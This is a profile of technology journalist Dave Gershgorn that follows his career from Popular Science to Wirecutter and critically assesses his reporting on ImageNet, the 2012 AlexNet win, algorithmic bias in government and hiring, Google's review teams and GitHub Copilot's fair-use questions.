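# Dave Gershgorn: Career and Reporting on Artificial Intelligence

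## Career and publications, from Popular Science to Wirecutter

Dave Gershgorn is an American technology journalist who wrote about artificial intelligence from the mid-2010s to 2021. He was an editor at Popular Science, then covered AI as his beat at the business news site Quartz from August 2016 and at OneZero, a technology magazine on the publishing platform Medium, from 2019. In 2021 he wrote for The Verge, covered Microsoft at Insider and moved to Wirecutter, the product-recommendation service of The New York Times Company. His longer articles include a history of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition software. He also investigated ABIS, the US Defense Department's biometric database, and wrote about the legality of Copilot, GitHub's code-writing tool.

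### Education and first jobs

Gershgorn studied journalism as an undergraduate at Indiana University of Pennsylvania and later earned a master's at the City University of New York's journalism school. He worked as a news assistant at The New York Times. He also freelanced for The Wall Street Journal, The Village Voice and The Journal News, according to *Gershgorn swaps Insider for Wirecutter* (Ahmed, 2021).

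Early in his career, Gershgorn took photographs for WNYC, New York's public radio station, and wrote for Lens, the photography blog of The New York Times, according to Roush (2019), in *Quartz’s Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication*. He continued taking photographs at his next employer, a magazine, where he is credited with the portraits in one of its first long articles on an AI laboratory.

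### Popular Science and the start of the beat

Gershgorn was assistant technology editor at Popular Science, which has explained science and machines to general readers since 1872 and was then owned by the publisher Bonnier. In 2015, Google and Facebook were hiring AI researchers quickly and had begun to show outsiders what those researchers did. The magazine's readers needed the whole subject explained, starting with the basics.

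Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by hand. Facebook (2016) introduced the idea to its users with the problem of telling a car from a dog. People do this without thinking, but nobody can write rules that cover every photograph of every dog, so engineers give the software many labelled photographs, called training data, and let it work out the difference. The software is usually a neural network, a model made of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the answers come out right. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* points out that these networks do not copy real neurons precisely, so the word "neural" overstates the resemblance. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, preferred to picture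 a black box with 500 million knobs.

Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* used forks to explain how Google trains a network to recognise objects. Programmers show the network millions of labelled pictures of forks. Each of its 10 to 30 layers extracts something more complex than the layer before, starting with edges, then shapes, and finally the features that identify a fork. When the network gets a picture wrong, the team corrects it and tries again. Google's engineers then reversed the procedure and had the network produce pictures of things it had learned to recognise. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms, because people's arms had appeared in so many of the training pictures that the network treated them as part of the object.

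That small joke, in an article about strange pictures, involves the same mechanism as much of the bias Gershgorn later wrote about. A network learns whatever its examples have in common, including things nobody meant to teach it.

The rest of the article describes the "dreams". The engineers had the network exaggerate anything it recognised in a picture, so that a cloud slightly like a bird became more like a bird with each pass. They then zoomed in slightly on each result and fed it back in as the next picture. Starting from random noise, they got landscapes that matched no photograph. The magazine called these pictures "completely original representations of a computer's mind", which is too strong, because they amplify and recombine patterns from the training data. The same sentence also says that they derive from real objects.

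All of this came from a Google blog post by two engineers and an intern. The article is therefore a write-up, in which a journalist retells, and perhaps explains better, something that another organisation has already published. Original reporting relies on interviews, documents or observations that the reporter obtained. The distinction matters in judging any reporter's work on AI because AI companies publish so much about themselves. A write-up can be accurate and useful while still relying on the company's choice of facts.

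Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, from 2015, is original reporting. Gershgorn took the photographs at Facebook's New York office, and the text draws on an interview with LeCun in a conference room there. The lab now looks tiny, with about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers split between New York, Menlo Park in California and a new office of about five people in Paris. To illustrate the limits of its software, LeCun asked the interviewer to imagine someone picking up a bottle and leaving the room. A listener infers that the person stood up, walked and opened a door, and that the bottle is no longer there, but the software of 2015 could infer almost none of this.

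LeCun attributed the gap to how machines learn. In supervised learning, people label the examples, such as thousands of pictures of dogs, each marked as a dog. In reinforcement learning, as the article describes it, the machine makes a decision and receives only a "yes" or "no". This is a simplification, since the feedback is more often a score and may arrive only after a long series of actions, as in a video game. Unsupervised learning needs no labels or feedback, and LeCun thought that people learn mostly this way. "We have lots of ideas, they just don't work that well," LeCun said of attempts to build it. The article was right to focus on this problem, because the language models of the 2020s get most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in unlabelled text.

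Other parts have aged less well, including a long and hopeful passage on Facebook M, a digital assistant with human "AI trainers" who took over whenever the software failed. Alex LeBrun, who led the team behind it, hoped that within three years M would call the cable company and wait on hold for its users. Facebook closed the service in January 2018.

The article's weakness is that LeCun, the chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer, LeBrun and the head of translation all worked for Facebook, and no outsider assesses what they say. LeCun's belief that the company had the best facial recognition in the world goes unchecked. The article also doesn't question Facebook's use of DeepFace, a system with a claimed accuracy of more than 97 percent, to tag people in photographs automatically. It presents the tagging as a research result that reached users quickly, without mentioning whether the people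 in the photographs had agreed to it, which is the first thing Gershgorn's readers would have expected to learn a few years later.

Popular Science's *How Google Aims To Dominate Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does include an outside source, though one chosen by Google. The article reported that Google was giving away TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems. Google's own announcement, *TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga, 2015), presented the release as the next step after DistBelief, the internal system Google had used to build its neural networks since 2011. The magazine looked for the motive, comparing the release with Android, the phone software that Google gave away in 2007 and that had since taken 80 percent of the market.

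Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who had tried TensorFlow for about three months before its release, called the software a huge gift to researchers and planned to teach with it. But he also said, "Google is not a charity." A few companies were trying to hire most of the talented people in the field, and students who learned on Google's tools would leave university already liking them.

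The comparison with Android was a poor forecast. The article names Torch, a free library that LeCun had helped develop, as one of TensorFlow's two notable competitors, and dismisses both as small efforts. Facebook's researchers later based PyTorch on Torch, and within a few years PyTorch had overtaken TensorFlow in academic research. Manning's point about motive has held up better, and it applied to Facebook as much as to Google.

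### Quartz

Gershgorn joined Quartz in August 2016. Atlantic Media, the publisher of The Atlantic, launched the site in 2012 for international business readers and sold it to the Japanese company Uzabase in 2018. ISOJ's *Zach Seward*, a profile of one of the founders, calls it a "global business news startup"; Seward was at different times its editor in chief and chief executive. The World Economic Forum's *David Gershgorn* page gives his title as artificial intelligence reporter. Few general newsrooms had such a post in 2016. A business publication had a clear reason to create one, because the companies its readers worked for, invested in or competed with were reorganising themselves around machine learning.

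Gershgorn began covering government's role in AI early. His contributor page on Robohub, a robotics news site, lists an article on the reports about AI that the White House issued in late 2016. The best evidence of how much this coverage grew is the stories that other publications took from Quartz. Defense One, Government Executive, Nextgov and Route Fifty, which write for American officials and the military, shared an owner with Quartz until 2018 and regularly reprinted its articles.

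Four of his eleven stories in the Defense One archive are about surveillance. They cover police drones whose footage AI systems analyse, facial recognition at protests, cameras that federal agencies hid in streetlights, and a test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mug shots. Others deal with Google's rule against using its AI for weapons, technology companies that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon, and a predictive-policing firm that published its code so anyone could check it for bias. He shared the byline on the streetlight and Pentagon stories with Justin Rohrlich, a colleague at Quartz.

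Government Executive carried Gershgorn's reports on a Secret Service trial of facial recognition at the White House and on senators who asked whether AI could violate civil rights laws. Nextgov carried his year-end article about the world becoming aware of the problems with AI. Editors at both publications chose stories for people who work in government, so their selections understate how much he wrote about research and products.

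Gershgorn also covered news outside artificial intelligence. Route Fifty reprinted his article on the criticism that algorithms amplify the social problems they are supposed to fix, along with his news story about Florida's opioid lawsuit against two pharmacy chains. He wrote about a California law against weak passwords on internet routers as well.

### OneZero

On 29 May 2019 Roush reported that Medium had hired Gershgorn for OneZero, its new technology publication. Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, had started Medium in 2012 as a place where anyone could publish. By 2019 the company was also paying professional journalists to write for its own magazines, and it charged readers a subscription instead of selling advertising. It therefore had reason to publish long, exclusive articles, since few people will pay for brief news reports they can read free elsewhere.

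Gershgorn announced the move on Twitter, writing that he would be "doubling down" on AI and was "especially looking forward to covering where AI meets society and government". This is his clearest public description of the beat. It reads as a decision to do more of what he was already doing at Quartz, where he had written about streetlight cameras and the Secret Service. He wrote fewer stories about laboratory visits and product launches, which had been the core of AI coverage at Popular Science.

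Sources differ slightly on his title at OneZero. Ahmed calls him a staff writer, while an earlier, undated item on Talking Biz News, the trade site that also published Ahmed's and Roush's notices, uses "reporter". "Staff writer" is the better choice because it names a position, whereas "reporter" may only describe the work. The two notices also differ on his subjects. One lists AI and its effect on society, and the other lists AI, surveillance and Microsoft. The mention of Microsoft helps explain where he went next.

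### The Verge, Insider and Wirecutter

In the summer of 2021, Gershgorn wrote for The Verge, Vox Media's technology news site. *Federal agencies use facial recognition from private companies* (Gershgorn, 2021) summarised a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Fourteen federal agencies had told the auditors that they used privately built facial recognition in criminal investigations. Only one, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, was setting up a list of approved suppliers and a log of use. The others, including the FBI, had no process for keeping track. Gershgorn had by then reported on the subject for years.

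It is uncertain whether The Verge employed Gershgorn or bought articles from him as a freelancer. Neither notice about his later jobs lists the site among his employers, and Talking Biz News reports that he worked at OneZero immediately before Insider. This evidence best fits freelance or short-term work for The Verge.

Insider, a business news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, hired him as a senior reporter to cover Microsoft. (The site was called Business Insider before 2021 and has been again since 2023, so accounts of his career use both names.) He worked on its enterprise technology team, which covers software and services sold to businesses, and AI was now only part of his beat. He had left by 19 October 2021, after about three months if he started after his articles for The Verge.

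Ahmed announced on that date that Gershgorn was joining Wirecutter's personal computer and networking team and would start the following week. This is his last documented job change. It returned him to The New York Times Company, where he had been a news assistant and which had bought Wirecutter in October 2016, five years after the site was founded. OpenNews' *Wirecutter* describes a service whose staff test and report on thousands of products a year and recommend only what its writers and editors judge best. Ben Frumin had been editor-in-chief since January 2019 and led an editorial team that the NYU School of Professional Studies puts at 115 people.

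## Reporting on AI research: ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

Gershgorn wrote two articles for Quartz that explain deep learning through its people, its data and the contest in which researchers compared their systems. One is a history of ImageNet. Grainger College of Engineering's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) dates it to 26 July 2017, the day the organisers presented the contest's results for the last time. The other, published in June 2018, is an interview with Alex Krizhevsky, whose neural network won the contest in 2012.

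The approach suits the subject because most of the ideas in Krizhevsky's network were decades old, so a reader cannot learn from the mathematics alone why neural networks were unfashionable in 2008 and dominant by 2014. But the approach also relies mainly on contest scores and the winners' memories as evidence.

### Building ImageNet

In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, a new computer science professor at the University of Illinois, came to think that researchers were putting too much effort into algorithms and too little into the examples their software learned from. Gershgorn explained the reasoning using photographs of cats. Five photographs show at most five camera angles and five kinds of lighting, while 500 give the software far more examples for learning what cats have in common.

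Li needed a list of things to photograph and found one in WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller had started at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet arranges words by meaning, so that "dog" sits under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". Christiane Fellbaum, who worked on WordNet, had thought of illustrating each entry with a picture, but Li wanted hundreds of pictures for each.

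Gershgorn left out the useful detail that ImageNet's categories represent meanings rather than words. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) explain in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset, that each category is a set of synonyms for one concept. A river bank and a bank that lends money are separate categories, so photographs of one do not become training data for the other.

Li first planned to pay students $10 an hour to find the pictures, but a rough calculation showed that this would take 90 years. Other accounts give much lower figures. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), the slides for the talk that Gershgorn's article accompanied, estimates about 19 years, based on 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures per category, three checks per picture and a rate of two pictures a second. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a later history from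 Understanding AI, gives "more than 18 years".

These figures may all come from the same calculation. Nineteen years of labelling without a break is 600 million seconds, or about 167,000 hours. One person working 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year would need about 90 years to finish. At $10 an hour, the labelling would have cost nearly $1.7 million, and Li told Gershgorn that the project had won none of the federal grants she applied for.

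Li's team next tried having software choose the pictures and people correct its choices. They gave this up because a dataset made that way could only be as good as the software of its day. Then a graduate student mentioned Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. By Li and Deng's count, 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped build ImageNet this way.

The team gathered candidate pictures by sending each category's name to several search engines, in English and in translation. Only about one result in ten matched the category, so the workers had to pick out the correct ones. Gershgorn wrote that two people might be enough to settle whether a picture showed a cat, while a miniature husky might take ten rounds of checking.

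The 2009 paper supports this. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a sample of pictures, and the team used those votes to calculate how reliable later votes were. Two "yes" votes gave a 97% chance that a picture in the "cat" category was correct but only an 83% chance for "Burmese cat", so the team showed pictures of Burmese cats to more workers. A separate group checked a sample of the finished categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

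Gershgorn's figures for the 2009 dataset, 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, match the paper. He wrote that the dataset was complete at that point, but according to the paper, Deng and colleagues planned to reach about 50 million images within two years. They never reached that number. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. Gershgorn also wrote that the categories would extend to abstract ideas like love, but the 12 branches of the 2009 version were all physical things, such as mammals, tools and musical instruments. According to Understanding AI, Li had removed intangible nouns such as "truth".

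Everything in this part of the article comes from the people who ran the project. The article presents the Mechanical Turk workers as a solution to a labour shortage and as possible cheats, but quotes none of them. Smits and Wevers (2021) argue that image datasets owe some of their authority to accounts that obscure this labour and the subjective choices of the datasets' creators. Gershgorn did at least tell readers that the workers existed and earned pennies.

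### How the Toronto team won in 2012

From 2010, Li's group ran an annual contest on part of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each program then labelled new pictures whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. It could make five guesses per picture, and a picture counted as an error only if all five were wrong. This measure, known as top-5 error, allows for photographs that contain several objects when the official label names just one.

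Krizhevsky was then a graduate student at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s. Krizhevsky had read about researchers using graphics processors, the chips that draw video games, to train one of Hinton's earlier designs, and he thought they would also speed up networks with more layers. Training a network takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. A graphics processor has hundreds of units that can do these calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does only a few at once.

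According to Gershgorn, this cut the training time from weeks or even months to five or six days. The team's own description, which ImageNet (2012) published with the results, gives a similar figure of about a week on two Nvidia chips. Gershgorn's account is more cautious than that of Understanding AI, which claims the chips were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. At that ratio, training without them would have taken years.

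The speed mattered because the first attempts were poor. The team took six months to match the existing results on ImageNet and another six to reach the results it submitted. A year allows about 50 consecutive attempts at a week each, but only four at three months each.

Gershgorn's interview with Krizhevsky added details that are mostly missing from the research paper. Krizhevsky's fellow student Ilya Sutskever realised that the code could handle ImageNet. Hinton resisted at first because the network still had to learn from labelled pictures instead of working out the labels for itself. The name AlexNet came later. Wojciech Zaremba, a Google intern, had rebuilt the network from the published paper, and Google called that copy WojNet until it hired Krizhevsky. Gershgorn wrote that Krizhevsky had never talked to the media before, but that is hard to prove, and the article offers no evidence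 for it.

The official results allow a check on the size of the victory:

| Entry | Top-5 error | Lead over Tokyo | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training data | 15.32% | 10.86 points | 41% |
| Toronto, with the supplied data only | 16.42% | 9.75 points | 37% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.17% | – | – |

Toronto's error rate was 10.86 percentage points lower than Tokyo's 26.17%, a relative reduction of about 41% (10.86 / 26.17). In 2017 Gershgorn gave both figures, correctly calling the first a margin of 10.8 percentage points.

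In the 2018 interview this became a "10.8% margin", which is ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean that Toronto made 10.8% fewer errors than Tokyo, which would put Toronto's error rate at 23.3% and make its lead modest instead of large. Li and Krishna (2022) later made a worse mistake with the other number, writing in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 percent higher than the runner-up's. That is impossible, because the runner-up's accuracy was 73.8%, and 41 percent more than that is 104%.

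The size of Toronto's lead also depends on which of its entries is used. The familiar figures come from the one that drew on extra ImageNet pictures outside the contest's training set. With the same data as everyone else, Toronto led by 9.75 points, which was still a very large win. In a later analysis on the ImageNet site, the organisers found that the network beat the runner-up in nearly all categories.

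### Bigger data and human ability

Gershgorn wrote that the winning accuracy rose from 71.8% in 2010 to 97.3% in 2017, surpassing human abilities and effectively proving that bigger data leads to better decisions. The 2017 figure is slightly low, since the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives that year's winner an error of 2.25%, or 97.75% accuracy.

The contest's training set stayed about the same size throughout, so the improvement between 2010 and 2017 came from better networks and faster chips, and these numbers don't support the conclusion about data. The contest showed that a large dataset makes it possible to demonstrate how well good methods work, which is closer to what Li had argued. The 2012 results give a rough idea of how much extra data helped at the time. The additional pictures cut Toronto's error from 16.4% to 15.3%, a gain about a tenth the size of its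 lead over Tokyo.

The comparison with humans rests on just two annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues had them label contest pictures by choosing from a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Google's winning network from 2014 had an error of 6.8% on the first annotator's pictures, so the better-trained human was still ahead. The 5.1% became the "human" score that later networks beat.

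About 37% of that annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, in a contest with more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list. The network had more trouble with small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, which caused about a fifth of its errors and none of the human's. So the software overtook a diligent person at a sorting task that relied heavily on memory. Gershgorn's phrase "surpassing human abilities" suggests much more than that, although Li and Krishna also call the final scores "superhuman".

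Gershgorn was roughly right that an overfitted model does well on its training data and much worse on new examples. But he called the opposite failure "overgeneralizing", which is an odd name because models are meant to generalise well. The standard term is underfitting, which happens when a model is too simple to capture the pattern and does badly even on its training data. Li and Deng's slides include a chart that shows both failures with their usual names.

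ImageNet helped neural networks so much because more data reduces overfitting, though it does little for underfitting. Krizhevsky's network had 60 million adjustable values, enough to memorise a small dataset without learning anything useful from it. Even with 1.2 million pictures, the team also needed dropout to limit overfitting. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them.

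### Did one contest start the boom?

Gershgorn's main historical claim is that if the AI boom had one starting point, it was the moment the organisers announced the 2012 results. The article also mentions Hinton's decades of work and Nvidia's earlier research on speeding up networks. Matthew Zeiler, who won the contest in 2013, told him that the 2012 result had definitely triggered the boom, but added that speech recognition had produced promising results shortly before. Gershgorn drops the "if" in the 2018 interview, where Toronto wins and "the current AI boom was born".

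The claim is strong as an account of when researchers changed their minds. The winning error in 2011 was 25.8%, and Tokyo's second-place entry in 2012 did no better, so without Toronto's entry the contest would have shown almost no progress that year. The comparison is approximate because the organisers replaced some of the categories between the two contests. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used the same kind of network as Krizhevsky's.

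Li agrees about the date; she and Krishna call 2012 the biggest turning point for AI. But in their slides, Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among ImageNet's "unexpected outcomes" and credit the revolution to those networks and graphics processors. The dataset's creators had set out to improve object recognition, with no particular method in mind.

Understanding AI starts its account earlier and divides the credit between Hinton, Li and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error, layer by layer, to calculate how each connection should change. Yann LeCun used it in the 1990s to train networks that read handwritten cheques for banks. AlexNet was the same type of network as LeCun's, with eight layers instead of seven, but it had 60 million adjustable values, compared with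 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 version. Nobody in the 1990s had the chips or enough labelled pictures to train a network a thousand times larger. Nvidia made its chips practical for this kind of work with CUDA, a programming platform it announced in 2006 for scientific computing.

Data arguably deserves the most credit. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay that Li and Deng quote, compared several AI advances and found that the key algorithm was on average about 18 years old when the advance came, while the key dataset was less than three years old. AlexNet fits this pattern. But the graphics cards that the Toronto team used were also only about two years old, so the timing doesn't show whether the pictures or the chips mattered more. The 2012 contest is best described as the trigger for a boom whose causes had been building up for 25 years. Gershgorn's 2017 article covers most of those causes.

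More critical historians would start the story earlier, for a different reason. Denton and Hanna (2020) note that researchers often attribute unfair results to the absence of some groups from the training data, and respond by adding more people from those groups. They wanted instead to examine how and why such datasets come to exist. According to Royer's *Research summary* (2020), they argued that the field had neglected the histories, values and norms behind its data. The following year, Denton, Hanna and other colleagues applied this approach to ImageNet.

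From that point of view, the important decisions came before anyone entered a contest, when Li's team took its categories from WordNet and its photographs from the web. The categories for people turned out to be the worst. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, report that earlier studies had found these categories "highly problematic" and that the categories have since changed. Those studies date from 2019 and 2020, so Gershgorn could not have cited them. Still, he describes the labelling process in detail without asking who chose the labels for people, or whether the people in the photographs knew about it. He largely accepts Li's description of the project as mapping out "the entire world of objects".

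One passage does show how outside interests shaped the contest, a kind of detail that the organisers' own papers leave out. Alex Berg, one of the organisers, told Gershgorn that the team had tried to retire part of the contest in 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a single number to show how good they were.

### Recognition without understanding

Gershgorn ended his assessment of the technology in 2017 by warning that programs did not understand the pictures they labeled. A program could name an object, he wrote, without knowing what it was for, where it came from or how it interacted with its surroundings. He thought the same was true of speech recognition and much work on language, and said it was still unclear how researchers would get further.

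This was a fair description of the systems in the contest, and Li and Deng made the same point in their talk that day. They showed a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him presses a foot on the scale and others laugh. Recognition software could find the people, the room and the scale. Getting the joke also requires knowing that the foot raises the reading and that the man is unaware of it. General-purpose AI models in 2026 can usually explain a picture like this, including why the bystanders are laughing.

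## Reporting on bias, responsibility and training data

By 2018 governments and employers were using machine learning to make decisions about people, and Gershgorn's work for Quartz turned to who is responsible when such a decision is wrong. Most of these stories concern algorithmic bias, in which an automated system produces systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. Several are short write-ups of reports, letters and company announcements. His articles on hiring software and on GitHub Copilot contain more of his own reporting and raise harder legal questions.

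### Government agencies

Quartz's *AI experts want government algorithms to be studied like environmental hazards*, from 9 April 2018, described a plan by AI Now, an organisation that studies the social effects of AI, to make government agencies accountable for the systems they use. An agency would first define the system, narrowly enough to leave out spell-checkers. It would then disclose the mathematics, the training data and who would interpret the results. The public would hear about the system, and outside researchers would audit it. AI Now also wanted to bar companies that refused outside review from bidding for government work.

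The article writes up AI Now's report without any interviews. Its only other evidence is two investigations by other newsrooms, and it includes no response to the proposal from any agency or vendor. It doesn't explain what would make an agency act on a bad assessment. US environmental law requires federal agencies to study and publish the effects of a project, but the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. AI Now's report partly addressed this problem by proposing a way to challenge harmful systems, which the article describes only as people being able to "voice concerns".

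One of the two investigations needed more explanation. Gershgorn wrote that ProPublica had uncovered bias against black people in predicted rates of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that a risk score used in Florida gave a higher-risk label to 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23% of white ones. The vendor replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true, as these invented numbers show:

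| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 50 | 20 |
| Got a high-risk label | 60 | 24 |
| Got the label and reoffended | 40 | 16 |
| Share of labels that were right | 67% | 67% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who got the label | 40% | 10% |

The vendor's defence relies on the fifth row and ProPublica's criticism on the last. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool's labels cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also produce each kind of error at the same rate in both. An auditor must therefore decide which kind of fairness matters more. Another problem is that the data record new arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

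Gershgorn returned to risk scores later in 2018, when California passed a law replacing cash bail with them. Route Fifty ran the story, which said an algorithm would grade defendants starting in October 2019. This never happened because the bail industry forced a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020.

Quartz's *Senators are asking whether artificial intelligence could violate US civil rights laws* focuses on the responsibility of federal regulators. Seven members of Congress wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the FBI and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to ask whether they had checked AI used in commerce, surveillance and hiring for bias. Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren asked the EEOC whether such software could break the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Equal Pay Act or the Americans with Disabilities Act. They wanted answers by the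 end of September.

The article draws mainly on the letters from Congress, but Gershgorn added a comment from Joy Buolamwini, who researches bias in software that analyses faces. She told Quartz that agencies needed to get better at finding bias hidden "under the guise of machine neutrality". Gershgorn also cited a congressional hearing from that February. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, testified that a classmate's face-detection software had kept failing on him in the 1990s, some 20 years before the letters, because the people in its training pictures had much lighter skin.

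Congress was still working on the same question years later. GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a bill that would ban discriminatory algorithms, require independent audits and let people appeal an AI's decision to a human. The audits resemble what AI Now had proposed for government systems, but they would extend to private companies.

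### Google's review teams

Gershgorn's December 2018 Quartz article *Google created a ‘responsible innovation team’* describes three groups set up to review Google's work from within the company. One, which included ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, made the initial assessments. Senior specialists gave technical advice, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. Google said it had already completed more than 100 reviews, one of which had led it to hold back a facial recognition product.

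All of this came from a Google blog post. The article doesn't address how many of the 100 reviews had stopped or changed a product, or whether anyone outside Google could see the results. Without those facts, a reader can't tell whether the teams had any power. Final authority belonged to executives, who also had to meet the company's business goals.

The article also mistakenly attributes Project Maven, the contract that had led Google's employees to protest, to the Department of Homeland Security. It was a Defense Department contract to analyse images from military drones, as the technology magazine Verdict reports. Nextgov's reprint, *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018), repeats the error. The error matters because the employees objected to helping the military.

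Google's later record justifies more scepticism than the article showed. The company announced the promised outside advisory council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, after employees objected to some of its members. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reports that the Responsible Innovation team had moved into the company's compliance office. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, We Count's summary of a Wired report, states that the team was later restructured after its leader left. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

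Gershgorn's year-end article on AI's problems appeared on Nextgov with the line "Bias is just one of the problems." The line fits his own stories, some of which were about whether a product worked at all. He had recently reported that Amazon and Microsoft claimed to read emotions from faces, while experts called the science shaky. A year earlier, in a story that Government Executive reprinted, he reported that more than 50 experts had told the Department of Homeland Security that software could not do the "extreme vetting" of immigrants the department wanted. Removing bias would not help in either case if the software can't measure what its makers say it measures.

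### Who is liable for biased hiring software?

On 22 October 2018 Quartz published Gershgorn's article on employers' liability for biased hiring algorithms. Its best-known example is a résumé screener that treated being called Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as strong signs of a successful employee. *Help Wanted*, a report on hiring software that Rieke and Bogen (2018) wrote for the civil-rights group Upturn, cites Gershgorn's article for this example.

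The story came from an interview with Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer whose client had considered buying the screener. This is original reporting, but the evidence is thin because neither the client nor the vendor is identified and nobody else could examine the software. The client decided against buying it, so the example doesn't show that the software helped anyone named Jared get a job.

An employer might give résumé-screening software the résumés of 200 past employees and mark the 100 who got good performance reviews. The software turns each résumé into a list of traits, such as names, schools, sports and previous jobs, and compares how often each trait appears among the good employees and among the rest. It treats a name the same way as relevant experience, such as having managed a team of 12. If there were five Jareds and all five got good reviews, the name would perfectly predict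 a good review in this data, and the next Jared to apply would get a higher score.

Chance alone could produce this result. If half the employees are rated good, five people who share an irrelevant trait will all have good ratings about one time in 32. If 1,000 such traits each appear on five résumés, about 31 will look like perfect predictors by luck. More data and tests on new employees would rule out most of these.

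Lacrosse is harder to deal with because it may reflect a real pattern in the employer's records. Hilligoss, in *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination*, interprets the two traits as showing a preference for affluent white men that came from a skewed pool of past employees. A skewed pool isn't quite enough to explain it, because if everyone at the company had played lacrosse, the sport could not separate good employees from bad ones. Players must also have had better reviews, perhaps because managers favoured people like themselves. More data would only raise the software's statistical confidence in such a pattern.

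Deleting race and sex from the résumés does not solve the problem either, because other facts can stand in for them. Rieke and Bogen describe how Xerox found that distance from work best predicted how long people stayed. Distance was also closely related to race, and Xerox removed it from its model.

According to the article's headline, companies are responsible for bias in the hiring algorithms they use. This follows from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers both disparate treatment, or open discrimination, and disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice excludes a protected group at a much higher rate. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job, and the claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate.

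The Jared example shows that this defence can be too easy to make, because a vendor could truthfully say that the name had predicted good performance in the employer's records. Rieke and Bogen argued that regulators should therefore reconsider whether a correlation is enough to justify a hiring test.

Later lawsuits support Gershgorn's headline, but it is incomplete because software vendors may also be liable. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief*, from a law firm, discusses a case against the broadcaster Sirius XM, whose hiring software allegedly used postcodes, schools and work histories that stand in for race. The firm points out that an employer can't escape Title VII by buying the software from a vendor. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes such software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

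In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states. OnLabor, the blog that published Hilligoss, reported in December 2026 that a Colorado law on AI in hiring would take effect on 1 January.

### Copilot and fair use

Gershgorn also wrote about the people whose work becomes training data, in an article for The Verge on 7 July 2021. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had just announced Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI had trained the underlying model on public code from GitHub. When the web developer Kyle Peacock had Copilot write an "About Me" page for an invented person, the page included a link to the profile of a real programmer, David Celis.

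Gershgorn interviewed Celis and two legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey of Stanford. He took GitHub's position from its website and its chief executive's online posts. The company maintained that training on public data was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They are more likely to approve a transformative use, one that serves a new purpose.

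Lemley and Casey thought training should usually qualify as fair use, although no US court had directly said so. They compared it to Google Books, for which Google scanned more than 20 million books to make them searchable. In their paper *Fair Learning*, they argue that copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a machine should be allowed to copy a work if it does so only to learn the facts and ideas in it. The argument is weaker when the machine reproduces the expression, and Casey told Gershgorn that the law on output was "still blurry".

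Celis did not mind being in the training data but objected to losing credit. His licence lets others reuse his code if they name him, and he considered Copilot's output "absolutely derivative work". The link to his profile is poor evidence that the output is derivative, because a web address is not creative expression that copyright protects. It does show that the model could repeat something from its training data. The article would have helped its readers by including GitHub's estimate that about 0.1% of suggestions contained code copied word for word. Even a small percentage can mean many copies in a product that makes millions of suggestions.

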